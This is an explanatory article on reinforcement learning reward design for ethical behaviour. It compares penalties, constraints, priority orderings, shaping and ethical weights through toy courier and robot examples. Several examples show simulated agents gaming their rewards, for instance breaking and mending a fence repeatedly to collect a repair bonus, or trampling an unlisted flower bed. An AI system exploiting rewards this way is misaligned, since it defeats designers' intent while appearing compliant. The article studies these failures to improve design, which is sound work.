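# Reward Functions for Ethical Behaviour: Comparing Penalties and Constraints in Simulated Agents

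## Reward functions, penalties and constraints

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, calculated by a reward function that a designer usually writes. In the basic set-up, the agent has no other evidence of what the designer wants. If the function rewards speed but does not account for people in the agent's path, the agent learns to move fast without regard for their safety.

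Over the past decade, researchers have tried to make the training of such agents account for harm and unfairness, mostly in small simulated worlds where they can count every violation. They have subtracted penalties from the reward, capped the amount of harm, and ranked avoiding harm above completing the task. These designs can lead to different behaviour even with the same list of forbidden things, and a small example shows why.

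### A robot with two routes

In a simple example, a delivery robot moves through a simulated courtyard laid out as a grid. Its state is the information that affects what happens next, which here is its square and whether it still has the parcel. Its actions are moves to neighbouring squares. It earns 10 for delivering the parcel and loses 1 for each move. Two routes lead to the door. The short one takes three moves but passes a blind corner. In half of all attempts, someone steps out there and the robot knocks into them on its second move, then continues. The long route takes seven moves and meets nobody.

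A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "always take the short route". An episode is one attempt from start to finish. The return is the total reward collected in an episode, which is 10 − 3 = 7 on the short route and 10 − 7 = 3 on the long one. Over many episodes, the robot tries different moves and shifts towards those that led to higher returns. With the reward as written, it will settle on the short route and hit someone in half of its episodes.

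Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, set out the standard formal version, the Markov decision process. It consists of the states, the actions, the reward function, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which fixes how strongly the agent prefers early reward to late. With γ = 0.9, the 10 for delivery counts as 8.1 when it arrives on the third move and about 5.3 when it arrives on the seventh. Where chance plays a part the agent maximises the average, or expected, return. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula, which for a policy π comes to

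J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ for the second, and E stands for the average over everything that chance may do. Setting γ to 1 keeps the robot's arithmetic plain, and the reasoning is the same.

### Making a violation count

Suppose the designer defines each collision as a violation. Cost measures violations separately from the task reward, the part of the reward given for doing the job. If each collision has a cost of 1, the short route has an expected cost of 0.5 and the long route has a cost of 0.

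The oldest and simplest design is a fixed penalty:

reward = task reward − λ × cost

The factor λ is the penalty weight. The short route is now worth 7 − 0.5λ on average and the long route is still worth 3, so the robot switches to the long route when λ exceeds 8. At λ = 7, the robot still takes the short route and hits people, but its average score is lower. The weight a designer needs therefore depends on how much the agent gains from the violation, which the designer may not know in advance.

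Another option is to end the episode as soon as a violation occurs. A robot that hits someone on its second move then loses the rest of its reward, which is 10 for the delivery less 1 for the last move. In this courtyard, termination therefore acts like a penalty of 9, just enough to send the robot the long way round. The size of this penalty follows from the task reward and is not chosen by the designer. If the delivery reward were 8, the implicit penalty would drop to 7 and the robot would return to the blind corner. In a task where an agent can expect only losses after a violation, termination spares it those losses and so acts as a reward.

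A constraint takes the weight out of the designer's hands and asks for a limit instead:

maximise expected task return, subject to expected cost ≤ d

In most methods the cap d applies to the average over episodes. With d = 0.1, the robot can take the short route in one episode out of five, which gives an average cost of 0.1 and raises its average return from 3 to 3.8. An agent that maximises task reward under such a cap will commit violations up to the cap whenever they increase its task reward.

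The usual way to train under such a cap is the Lagrangian method, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange. It keeps the penalty formula but adjusts λ as training goes on:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (average cost − d))

Here η is a small step size, and the average covers the latest batch of episodes. While λ is below 8, the robot takes the short route, average cost is 0.5, and λ rises by 0.4η per batch. Above 8, it takes the long route, cost falls to 0, and λ falls by 0.1η per batch. λ therefore settles into fluctuating around 8, with about one batch on the short route for every four on the long one. This is the same one-in-five mixture as before, but nobody had to calculate the value 8 beforehand. The cap holds for the training run as a whole, but the policy at any given moment may be well over or well under it.

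A priority ordering removes the exchange rate. Among all policies with the lowest expected cost, the agent must choose the one with the highest task return. This ordering is also called lexicographic, because in alphabetical order the second letter matters only between words that share the first. The robot would take the long route whether it was seven moves long or seven hundred. The ranking can have more than two levels. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, studied an autonomous vehicle with three values, which were safety, comfort and achievement (the vehicle's own task). The vehicle learned different behaviour depending on how they ranked these values.

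All of these except termination deal in averages, and averages can hide a disaster. A robot that hits ten people in one episode and nobody in the next ninety-nine has an average cost of 0.1 and satisfies the cap. A per-episode objective scores each episode on its own totals first and averages afterwards:

maximise E[f(R, C)]

where R is the episode's task return, C its cost, and f a scoring function of the designer's choice. If f gives an episode its task return when C is at most 1 and −10 otherwise, the episode with ten victims scores −10 however clean the others were. The function has to bend somewhere, because with f = R − λC the average of the scores is just the fixed penalty over again. It also has to bend far enough. Suppose f gave 0 to any episode with a collision and the plain task return to the rest: the short route would average 3.5 against the detour's 3, and the robot would take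 it. An agent trained this way generally needs its running totals as part of its state, since the best next move can depend on how much cost the episode has already seen.

### Deciding what counts, and deciding how much

All of these designs assume that the cost has already been defined. Defining it is called reward specification in the literature, and it involves deciding which events count as violations and writing a detector, the code that decides whether one has occurred. Combining the cost with the task reward is called embedding. The two steps are easy to confuse because both end in numbers inside the same function. In the courtyard, a detector that registers collisions but misses people who fall over while jumping clear is a specification fault, which no value of λ can fix. If the detector is perfect but λ = 5 is too small, the fault is in the embedding, and a larger λ fixes it.

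*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) formally defines an ethical embedding, which combines a task reward and an ethical reward so that every policy optimal for the combined reward is also optimal for the ethical one. The procedure sets the ethical weight to the smallest value that guarantees this. The result is a fixed penalty tuned until the agent behaves as it would under a priority ordering; for the robot, a penalty just above 8 would do. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes the same step as converting a multi-objective environment into a single-objective one. The guarantee covers only the embedding, so if the ethical reward is wrong, the agent will be optimal for the wrong thing. According to *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), specification errors may be frequent with current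 methods.

Duty-based rules are the easiest moral ideas to turn into numbers because they apply to acts. The detector returns 1 when the agent does something forbidden or fails to do something obligatory, and 0 otherwise. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) found four papers by one team that use the public civility game. In this game, rubbish blocks an agent's path, and the agent can carry it to a bin, throw it at another agent or toss it aside. One version gives +1 for using the bin, 0 for tossing the rubbish aside without hitting anyone, and −1 for hitting the other agent, which separates prohibited acts from those that are merely not praiseworthy.

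When a reward function penalises harmful outcomes, someone has to decide how large each penalty should be. Abel and colleagues do this in a simulated dilemma called Burning Room, in which a person sends a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. The reward drops by 10 if the object burns. If the robot burns, the reward drops by 5 when the person cares more about the object and by 20 when the person cares more about the robot. The robot does not know which the person cares about more, but it can ask, which reduces the reward by 0.5. It can also take a slower route that avoids the flames.

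Abel and colleagues conclude that the robot should ask first in a fire, but their published values support this only for some starting beliefs. At even odds, asking is worth at most 5.6 on average, while taking the slow route without asking is worth 5.7. Asking is better only if the robot already thinks the odds are better than five to three that the object matters more. If the penalty for asking had been 0.3, asking would have been better at even odds too. Although this is a toy example, it shows how much an agent's behaviour can depend on a number that a designer picked for convenience.

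Fairness depends on how several parties fare relative to each other, so a detector that checks a single action by one agent cannot detect it. Ghasemi and Crowley mention two standard ways of combining the returns of several agents into one number to maximise, which are to add them up or to take the return of the worst-off agent (the max–min criterion). Suppose one policy gives two agents 9 and 1, and another gives them 4 and 4. The first policy is better by the sum, 10 to 8, and the second is better by max–min, 4 to 1. To define a cost, a designer could set a floor of 3 and measure how far the worst-off agent falls below it, which is 2 under the first policy and 0 under the second. Unlike a broken rule, this shortfall is known only once the episode is over.

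Ghasemi and Crowley observe that researchers tend to express duties as constraints and outcomes as rewards. This is more a habit than a logical necessity, because the civility game puts a duty into the reward, and a cap on the number of people injured constrains an outcome. The choice of moral theory mainly affects the specification and leaves most of the embedding open.

### Where the approach came from

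Machine ethics, the study of how machines ought to behave towards people and other machines, relied at first mostly on logic. Designers wrote explicit rules and the system reasoned from them. Abel and colleagues objected that such systems need all or most of their principles in advance, and cannot act sensibly while still unsure what is right. They proposed reinforcement learning as a more general framework, with an unusual feature: the true ethical reward function is a hidden fact about the world, which the agent has to discover from evidence. (The technical name for a problem with hidden facts is a partially observable Markov decision process.)

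Their simplest illustration is Cake or Death, a puzzle they took from Stuart Armstrong. An agent assigns equal probability to two hypotheses, that baking cakes is ethical and that killing people is. Baking one cake is worth 1 if the first is true, killing three people is worth 3 if the second is true, and the wrong choice is worth 0. Baking straight away has an expected value of 0.5, and killing straight away has an expected value of 1.5. Asking a companion first carries no penalty and has an expected value of 2, so the best policy is to ask and then do whatever the companion says is ethical, even if that means killing three people.

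Later researchers mostly kept the framework, with an ethical reward that the designer writes or the agent learns from demonstrations. Vishwanath and colleagues systematically reviewed the literature published before 4 January 2024. Their search returned 605 results, of which they kept 62 according to their introduction but 48 according to their methods section. They grouped papers by the part of the learning system that was changed. Twenty-two papers changed the reward function and eight changed the policy function, with three counted in both groups. Only two papers are listed under partially observable problems, the type Abel and colleagues had recommended. Thirteen used several separate objectives, and only three are listed under constrained or safe reinforcement learning.

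Vishwanath and colleagues also found that research teams seldom shared test environments and generally compared an ethical agent with one that had no ethics. Such a comparison can show that a penalty has an effect, but not whether it works better or worse than a constraint. The reviewers nevertheless advise researchers to take it as established that constrained, multi-objective and safe reinforcement learning can achieve much of what ethical behaviour requires, and to concentrate on how to represent ethics in the objectives and constraints. This shift from embedding to specification seems premature when so few of the papers had tested one embedding against another.

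### Moral or merely compliant

A robot that learns to take the long route may be behaving morally, or it may only have learned to stay within a rule. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) address this question using metanormative theory, the part of philosophy that studies what moral, prudential and other standards have in common. They treat the ordinary reward function as the agent's self-interest, so a policy that maximises it is best for the agent and in that sense rational. On the standard philosophical view, morality is a separate domain that can conflict with self-interest, so it needs its own reward function. An agent's behaviour is then moral if its policy is the best, right or fitting one according to that function. They contrast this with research on norms in multi-agent systems, where it is natural to call behaviour moral if it complies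 with a given set of norms.

Knoks and Slavkovik apply this criterion to an experiment by Noothigattu and colleagues, who got Pac-Man to play well without eating ghosts by switching between two policies. One policy maximised game points. The other maximised rewards inferred from demonstrations, and those rewards mixed game points with disapproval of ghost-eating. Because no function represented morality alone, Knoks and Slavkovik see no principled basis for calling the behaviour moral, however few ghosts Pac-Man ate. Cake or Death meets the criterion because it has a true ethical utility function, but the moral theory in that function is very odd, since killing three people is the right thing to do in one of its states.

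They prefer the ranked values of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which keep several moral considerations separate, but object that the ranking never changes. Saving a drowning child outweighs a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in another situation the promise might outweigh some other aspect of welfare. They also object that the agent's own achievement may rank above some of the moral values, so the agent will sometimes choose the more rational policy over the more moral one.

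The criterion separates courtyard designs that a safety report might group together. The robot that takes the short route in one episode out of five complies with its cap of 0.1, but its policy is not the best by the cost function, because it could have avoided hitting anyone. Under a priority ordering, the robot is both compliant and, in Knoks and Slavkovik's sense, moral.

A designer might reply that conduct is all anyone can test, and that two robots that always take the long route are equally safe for the person at the corner, whatever functions produce their behaviour. This seems right for preventing harm, but it leaves open which conduct to test. Ghasemi and Crowley, who want agents with stable dispositions, would change the incentives or the agent's partners and see whether the good behaviour survives. If each move subtracts 3 from the reward instead of 1, the detour earns 12 less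 than the short route. As both robots go on learning, the one with a fixed penalty of λ = 9 goes back to hitting people, because its expected loss at the corner is only 4.5. The robot with the priority ordering stays on the long route.

The reply also undervalues the criterion, since it concerns a policy and a reward function and makes no claim about hidden motives. Knoks and Slavkovik do not regard the criterion as decisive. Its practical value may lie in keeping cost in a separate function, which lets a designer work out how far a trained policy falls short of the best available one. The designer cannot do this once cost has been blended into the task reward.

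## How large a penalty must be to prevent harm

A penalty prevents a violation only if it outweighs the gain from it. Consider a simulated courier that earns 10 for reaching its goal and loses 1 for each step. The safe route takes 8 steps, so it returns 10 − 8 = 2. A shortcut takes 4 steps but breaks a garden fence. If the penalty for breaking the fence is λ, the shortcut returns 10 − 4 − λ = 6 − λ. A courier that maximises its return will therefore take the safe route if λ is greater than 4.

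The 10 for delivery does not affect this threshold, because the courier earns it on either route. The threshold depends only on the difference between the routes, which is four steps at 1 each. Researchers still build test environments around the same conflict. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places a newcomer in a simulated community with a hidden rule and subtracts λ from its reward for each violation. Every test episode is designed so that an agent taking the shortest path would break the rule.

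### Missed and late penalties

The threshold of 4 assumes that the detector registers every broken fence. If it catches only half of them, the shortcut loses 0.5λ on average, and λ must exceed 8. If it catches one in ten, λ must exceed 40.

Delay has a similar effect. Suppose the detector catches every broken fence but the penalty arrives 10 steps late, and the courier discounts it by a factor of 0.9 per step. (The other rewards stay undiscounted here, to isolate the effect of the delay.) Since 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35, λ must exceed 4 ÷ 0.35, or about 11.5. A delay of 20 steps raises the threshold to 33, and a delay of 50 steps raises it to 776. The general rule for a single violation is

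λ > gain ÷ (q × γᵏ)

where the gain is the extra task return from the violation, q is the chance that the detector catches it, and k is the delay in steps. A courier facing both faults, with q = 0.5 and k = 10, needs a λ of about 23.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a broader result for systems without randomness in which an agent must stay out of certain failure states. Failure can become unavoidable before it happens, as when a car is moving too fast to stop before a wall. If there is an upper limit on the number of steps between those two moments, there is a finite penalty above which every optimal policy avoids failure wherever possible and does the task as well as any safe policy can. The paper's formula for a sufficient penalty divides a bound on the agent's gain by γ raised to that number of steps, so the penalty grows exponentially with delay, as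 the courier's does. The theorem covers only a ban on all failures. If the designer allows a small risk, there may be no penalty weight that reliably produces the intended policy.

### Paying, quitting and breaking things to mend them

With λ = 3, the courier breaks the fence on every delivery and still gets a return of 3, one more than on the safe route. The penalty is too small to deter it, so lost points in a training log are not evidence that the agent is learning to stop. The same weight can also deter harm in one place but not in another. Setting λ to 5 is enough on this street, but suppose that on a second street the shortcut takes 2 steps and the safe route 9. Breaking the fence there returns 8 − 5 = 3, compared with 1 for going round.

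A designer might respond by setting λ very high, but that can make the courier quit. Suppose the safe route takes 12 steps and returns −2, and the courier can quit at the start for a return of 0. The courier takes the shortcut when λ is below 6 and quits when λ is above 6. No penalty produces a safe delivery, because λ doesn't affect the choice between the safe route and quitting. The designer has to change the task reward instead. If delivery earns 15, the safe route returns 3, and any λ above 8 makes it the best option.

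Discounting can cause the same refusal. If the courier discounts all its rewards at 0.9, the original 8-step route is worth about −0.9, because the delivery reward comes last. A penalty large enough to rule out the shortcut then leaves quitting as the best choice. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the harm. If the shortcut endangered people, quitting would be right, and an agent that ranked safety above the task would also quit.

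Rewarding repair can encourage the agent to cause damage. Suppose λ is 5, which is enough to protect the fence, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for mending a broken fence, which takes one step. The courier can now break the fence, mend it and deliver, for a return of 6 − 5 − 1 + 3 = 3, which is higher than the safe route's 2. To prevent this, the bonus must stay below λ − 3.

If the bonus for mending the fence is large enough, the courier earns the most reward by repeatedly breaking and mending it until the episode ends, instead of making the delivery. With a bonus of 8, each round adds a net reward of 1, because the penalty subtracts 5 and the two steps subtract 2.

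### Penalties that cancel out

One way to remove the profit is to make the bonus refund the penalty exactly, so that breaking and mending the fence earns nothing overall. This is a case of potential-based shaping, a technique that designers normally use to speed up learning with extra hints. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the following amount to the reward for each move from s to the next state s′:

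F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that adding F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The reason is easiest to see with γ = 1. Over a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, the added rewards are

(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + (Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)) = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

When the shaping rewards are summed, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. These terms cancel even with a discount factor below 1, leaving γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the episode ends, the designer sets the final state's potential to 0. If it continues forever, the γᵀ term approaches 0, provided the potentials are bounded. The total in both cases is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes Φ as a credit attached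 to each state, which every policy starting there loses. Since all policies lose the same amount, their ranking cannot change.

A penalty in this form therefore cannot deter anything. Suppose Φ is −5 while the fence is broken and 0 otherwise, again with γ = 1. Breaking the fence subtracts 5 from the total reward, and mending it adds 5. If the courier delivers without mending the fence, the move into the final state also adds 5, because the potential goes back to 0. The total reward for the shortcut is still 6, so the courier still takes it.

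With γ = 0.9 and an episode that never ends, the agent recovers the penalty gradually. Breaking the fence loses 4.5, and each later step with the fence still broken earns 0.5. These later rewards add up to 4.5 after discounting. This is why *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects the common claim that a loop generates no shaping reward. Single moves in a loop can earn shaping reward, but no policy can raise its discounted total by looping.

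The converse of the theorem also holds, so among rewards added to individual moves, only the potential-based form is certain to preserve the optimal policies in every environment. A designer who wants a penalty to change behaviour must therefore give up that guarantee. One option is to withhold the final refund if the fence is still broken. The shortcut then returns 1, but breaking and mending the fence returns 5, so the courier will do that. This may be acceptable for a fence, but not for a person, because recovering from an injury does not undo it.

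*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that potential-based shaping also preserves Nash equilibria in games with several agents. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

### A weight that is certain to be large enough

An ethical embedding aims to change the optimal policy into an ethical one. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, proved when a large enough weight on the ethical reward exists and gave an algorithm for finding it.

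They divide the ethical reward into two parts. The normative part, R_N, is negative when the agent violates a norm and 0 otherwise. The evaluative part, R_E, is positive when the agent does something praiseworthy and 0 otherwise. A policy is ethical if it achieves the highest possible value on both parts. It is ethical-optimal if it also has the highest task return of all ethical policies. The agent trains on the combined reward

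R₀ + w(R_N + R_E)

where R₀ is the task reward and w is the ethical weight. For the courier, R_N is −1 for each broken fence, R_E is always 0, and w is the same as λ.

*Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) explains at greater length how to derive these rewards from a moral value. The designer lists norms that prohibit, permit or oblige actions, and scores actions from −1 for strongly blameworthy to 1 for strongly praiseworthy. Each broken norm adds −1 to R_N. R_E keeps only the positive scores, so a blameworthy but permitted action gets 0.

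Separating the two parts is meant to stop an agent from accumulating good deeds while ignoring norms, but the combined reward adds them under one weight, so praise could in principle offset a violation. The theorem avoids this by assuming that at least one ethical policy exists. If the courier could help an injured person only by breaking the fence, and helping was praiseworthy, no policy would be best on both parts and the theorem would not apply. The 2022 version also requires an ethical policy to violate no norms, which excludes any situation where every option breaks one. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover moral dilemmas, where a designer may most need help.

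Where an ethical policy does exist, the proof is short. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give the fullest version:

1. Take an unethical policy that is optimal at the current weight. In at least one state, its ethical value falls short of an ethical policy's.
2. Raise w until this shortfall outweighs whatever the policy gains on the task. The policy is no longer optimal, and raising w further cannot make it optimal again.
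3. Repeat this for every unethical policy, and keep the largest weight needed.

The last step works because a problem with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same state. An infinite problem may have no largest weight. For example, if a courier could gain 1 by doing damage of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on without end, λ would have to exceed 2, 3, 4 and so on to deter it, and no finite value would be enough for every case.

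Checking every policy would take too long even in a small world, so the algorithm considers only the convex hull, the set of policies that are best for at least one ethical weight. The courier has three main options. The shortcut has a task value of 6 and an ethical value of −1, the safe route has 2 and 0, and quitting has 0 and 0. The shortcut is best for weights below 4 and the safe route for weights above 4. Quitting is never best, so it is not on the hull.

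After computing the hull, the algorithm picks out the policy with the highest ethical value and the runner-up, and finds the weight at which they tie:

w = (runner-up's task value − top policy's task value) ÷ (top policy's ethical value − runner-up's ethical value)

For the courier, the threshold weight is (6 − 2) ÷ (0 − (−1)) = 4, and any larger weight is enough. The other policies do not affect the threshold because, as the weight w rises, the best policy moves along the hull in order of increasing ethical value, and the last change is from the policy with the second-highest ethical value on the hull to the one with the highest.

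The penalty required depends on which starting states the designer includes. If a courier starts at the fence, with the goal one step away through it and nine steps away by the safe route, breaking through saves eight steps, so λ must be above 8 to prevent it. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* reports a larger increase in a simulation where an agent should rescue drowning people. A weight of 0.53 was enough from the usual starting state, but 3.56 was needed to cover every state. The state that required the largest weight was one in which the agent had almost reached its goal and had to turn back for a rescue.

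### The Public Civility Game

The main example in these papers is a single-agent version of the civility game, in which the other agent follows a fixed routine. The learning agent gets 20 at its destination and −1 otherwise. It also gets 10 for putting the rubbish in the bin and −10 for throwing it at the other agent. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues found three policies on the part of the hull they needed:

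| Policy | Task value | Norm value | Praise value | Best when w is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unethical: throws the rubbish out of the way regardless of the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Regimented: avoids hitting the other agent | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | between 0.24 and 0.7 |
| Ethical: takes the rubbish to the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

At w = 0.7 the Ethical policy is worth 0.59 + 0.7 × 2.4 = 2.27, the same as the Regimented one, so the researchers suggest a slightly higher weight of 0.71. A weight just above 0.24 is enough to stop the agent from hitting anyone, and the rest of the increase is needed to make it use the bin. This is partly because the reward of 10 for using the bin is delayed, so it is worth only 2.4 at the start. That is consistent with the training discount factor of 0.7, since 0.7⁴ is about 0.24.

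The weight also depends on the scale of the ethical rewards. In the 2022 version, these rewards are 1 and −1 instead of 10 and −10, and the weight must exceed 7. The paper's training section still gives the weight as 0.71, but according to its own table, the Unethical policy is best at that weight. The figure looks carried over from the earlier version, because the reported ethical return of 2.4 also fits the larger rewards. A published weight is therefore of little use to another designer without the scale of the rewards.

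Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tested the result with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. The agent trained for 5,000 iterations, and its returns settled at those of the Ethical policy in fewer than 1,500 episodes. The test confirms the calculation in a world small enough to solve exactly, but it provides little evidence about larger worlds, where computing the hull is impractical.

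### Several agents

In *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025) replaced the exact calculation with repeated training. They used five agents on a 16 × 32 grid, with each agent seeing only a 9 × 9 area. An earlier version of the method had handled two agents on a 3 × 4 grid.

In one game, agents collect apples and need 15 to survive. Two of the five agents gather efficiently, while the other three often lose the apples they try to pick up. An agent can put apples in a shared donation box or take them out. It loses 1 point of reward per step until it has enough apples to survive, gains 1 for each apple, and loses 1 for each apple it donates. The ethical reward is 0.7 for donating after reaching 15 apples, and −1 for taking from the box without justification.

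The researchers first trained the agents with an ethical weight of 10, to get an example of ethical behaviour, and then with a weight of 0. For each agent they calculated the weight at which its returns under the two sets of policies would tie, and they took the largest. This came from one of the efficient gatherers:

−164.65 + 15.33w = −125.33 − 0.28w

The solution is just over 2.5, so the researchers retrained the agents with a weight of 2.6. They would have repeated the process if the ethical returns had fallen short of the first run's, but one round was enough. With a weight of 0, at least one of the five agents died in every simulation. With a weight of 2.6, all five survived in every simulation, and they took no unethical actions in 1,000 simulations of 500 steps each. Only actions with a negative ethical reward counted as unethical, so an agent's failure to donate when it had plenty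 would not have counted.

Mayoral-Macau and colleagues acknowledge that they lose the theoretical guarantee because their deep learning methods may not converge to an equilibrium. That guarantee was already weaker than the one for a single agent, where every optimal policy is ethical once the weight is large enough. With several agents, the definition requires only that at least one equilibrium be ethical, so the agents might settle into one that is not. The 1,000 clean simulations are good evidence about these trained agents in this game, but they do not show that a new training run would produce agents that behave the same way.

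### What the guarantees leave out

The theorems describe optimal policies, but a trained agent may not learn one. In the Public Civility Game with w = 0.71, the Ethical policy is worth 2.294 and the Regimented one 2.27, so an agent whose estimates are off by a few hundredths could settle on the wrong one. A larger weight widens the gap and in theory does no harm, but Massiani and colleagues note that very large penalties can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems. *CSPO* (2026) adds that they can make the updates to a neural network more erratic and the resulting policy too cautious. These problems are among the reasons to look for the smallest sufficient weight, although that weight also leaves the least room for error.

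Entropy-regularised learning methods cannot make an agent perfectly safe. They reward it for varying its behaviour, which helps it explore, so every action keeps some chance of being chosen. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proves that a large enough penalty can bring such an agent within any chosen non-zero tolerance of perfect safety. At a typical regularisation strength (a temperature of 1), a courier choosing once between the two routes would take the shortcut 27% of the time at λ = 5 and 0.25% at λ = 10.

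Detector errors are harder to fix. A larger λ makes up for violations that the detector misses at random, but not for a kind that it always misses, such as the falls of people jumping clear of the delivery robot. It also increases the penalty for false alarms. Suppose the detector catches half of all broken fences but also reports one on a quarter of safe deliveries. The expected reward is then 2 − 0.25λ for the safe route, 6 − 0.5λ for the shortcut and 0 for quitting. The courier does best to take the shortcut when λ is below 12 and to quit when it is above 12, so no value of λ makes the safe route its best choice.

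The guarantees also don't cover harms that the designer did not list. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses formal logic to decide whether an action violates a set of norms, and applies a fixed punishment if it does. This can make the detector apply the written norms accurately, but it cannot add a missing norm. Suppose the courier has a third route, which takes 5 steps, returns 5, and tramples a flower bed that no norm covers. Once λ exceeds 1, the courier stops breaking the fence and goes through the flower bed instead, and no increase in λ will move it to the safe route. The embedding algorithm would return a weight just above 1 and classify this policy as ethical-optimal.

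## What a weighted penalty cannot express

A weighted penalty cannot express some objectives, even when the detector is perfect and the designer can choose any weight. Suppose an agent can follow one of two policies. Policy A returns 10 with 2 violations in every episode, and policy B returns 6 with none. The designer allows an average of 1 violation per episode. If the agent chooses between A and B by tossing a fair coin before each episode, it averages 1 violation and a return of 8, the highest average return possible with these two policies under the cap.

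A fixed penalty gives the agent no reason to toss the coin. With a penalty weight of λ, A scores 10 − 2λ and B scores 6, so A is better when λ is below 2 and B is better when it is above 2. At exactly 2, A, B and every mixture of them score 6, including a mixture that follows A in nine episodes out of ten and averages 1.8 violations.

The coin toss meets the cap of 1 violation only on average. Each episode has either 2 violations or none, so if the designer meant the cap to apply to each episode, the agent breaks it half the time.

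### Policies that no weight makes best

Now add policy C, which returns 7 with exactly 1 violation in every episode. A designer who allows at most 1 violation in any episode should want C, since A breaks the cap and B returns less. Under a penalty of λ per violation, C is worth 7 − λ. It beats A only when λ is above 3 and beats B only when λ is below 1, so no weight makes it the best policy. If C returned 9, any weight between 1 and 3 would make it the best policy.

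A graph with violations on the horizontal axis and return on the vertical axis shows the difference. The straight line from B to A passes through a return of 8 at 1 violation, so a policy with 1 violation lies above the line if it returns 9 and below it if it returns 7. A fixed weight can pick out only policies on the outer edge, the convex hull that the embedding algorithm searches. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, note that this limits any experiment that tries a range of weights. However many weights the researchers try, they will find only policies on the hull.

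If only averages matter, the designer loses nothing by missing C, because the coin toss has the same average violations and a higher return. An agent that is allowed to randomise between two policies can reach every point on the line between them, which fills in any dent in the graph. C matters when the designer cares about what happens in each episode, or will not accept an agent that decides at random whether to do harm.

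### When the cap applies to the average

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an everyday task that defeats every fixed choice of weights. An agent patrols a hub and two sites. From the hub it must move to one of the sites, and from a site it can either stay or go back to the hub. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site, and otherwise as much time as possible at the hub. (These are minimum requirements instead of caps, but the mathematics is the same.)

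Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for each step at the hub, λ₁ for each step at the first site and λ₂ for each step at the second. If both weights are below 1, it spends half its time at the hub, which leaves too little for the sites. If either weight is above 1, its best policy is to stay forever at the site with the higher weight. If both are 1, every policy earns the same reward.

An agent that always makes the same move from the same place cannot meet the requirements. One solution is to choose between the two permitted moves with equal probability, so that the agent spends a third of its time in each place. Another is to go to the first site, stay there for one extra step, return to the hub and do the same at the second site. This six-step cycle also gives a third to each place, but the agent has to remember which site it visited last and how long it has been there.

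The Lagrangian method does not settle on either solution. The agent keeps switching policies as the weights rise and fall, like the delivery robot that alternated between its two routes, so a designer who stops training and keeps the latest policy does not get the mixture. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues observed this on the patrol task, where the probability of staying at the first site jumped between 0 and 1. No single policy met the requirements, although the probability averaged exactly a third over the whole run.

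Their remedy is to keep adjusting the weights after training. They add the weights to the agent's state and train it to act well whatever their values. During deployment, a weight rises while the agent is behind on that requirement and falls while it is ahead, so the weight tracks the accumulated shortfall. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that such an agent meets its requirements in the long run with probability 1, provided that some policy can exceed every requirement. Its average return comes within a margin of the best possible, and the margin shrinks with the step size. In a larger test with four zones, which needed 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the agent's time, all 100 runs met the requirements. The guarantee still concerns a long-run average, so the agent can fall short for a time if it does well enough at other times to compensate.

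### When the cap applies to each episode

Let G stand for an episode's two totals, its task return and its violations, and let u be the scoring function. A designer can apply u after averaging, or before it, as in a per-episode objective:

utility of the average: u(E[G])

average of the utility: E[u(G)]

Researchers call the first scalarised expected returns and the second expected scalarised returns. Suppose u equals the task return when there is at most 1 violation, and 0 otherwise. The four options then score as follows:

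| Policy | Utility of the average | Average of the utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 6 |
| C | 7 | 7 |
| Coin toss between A and B | 8 | 3 |

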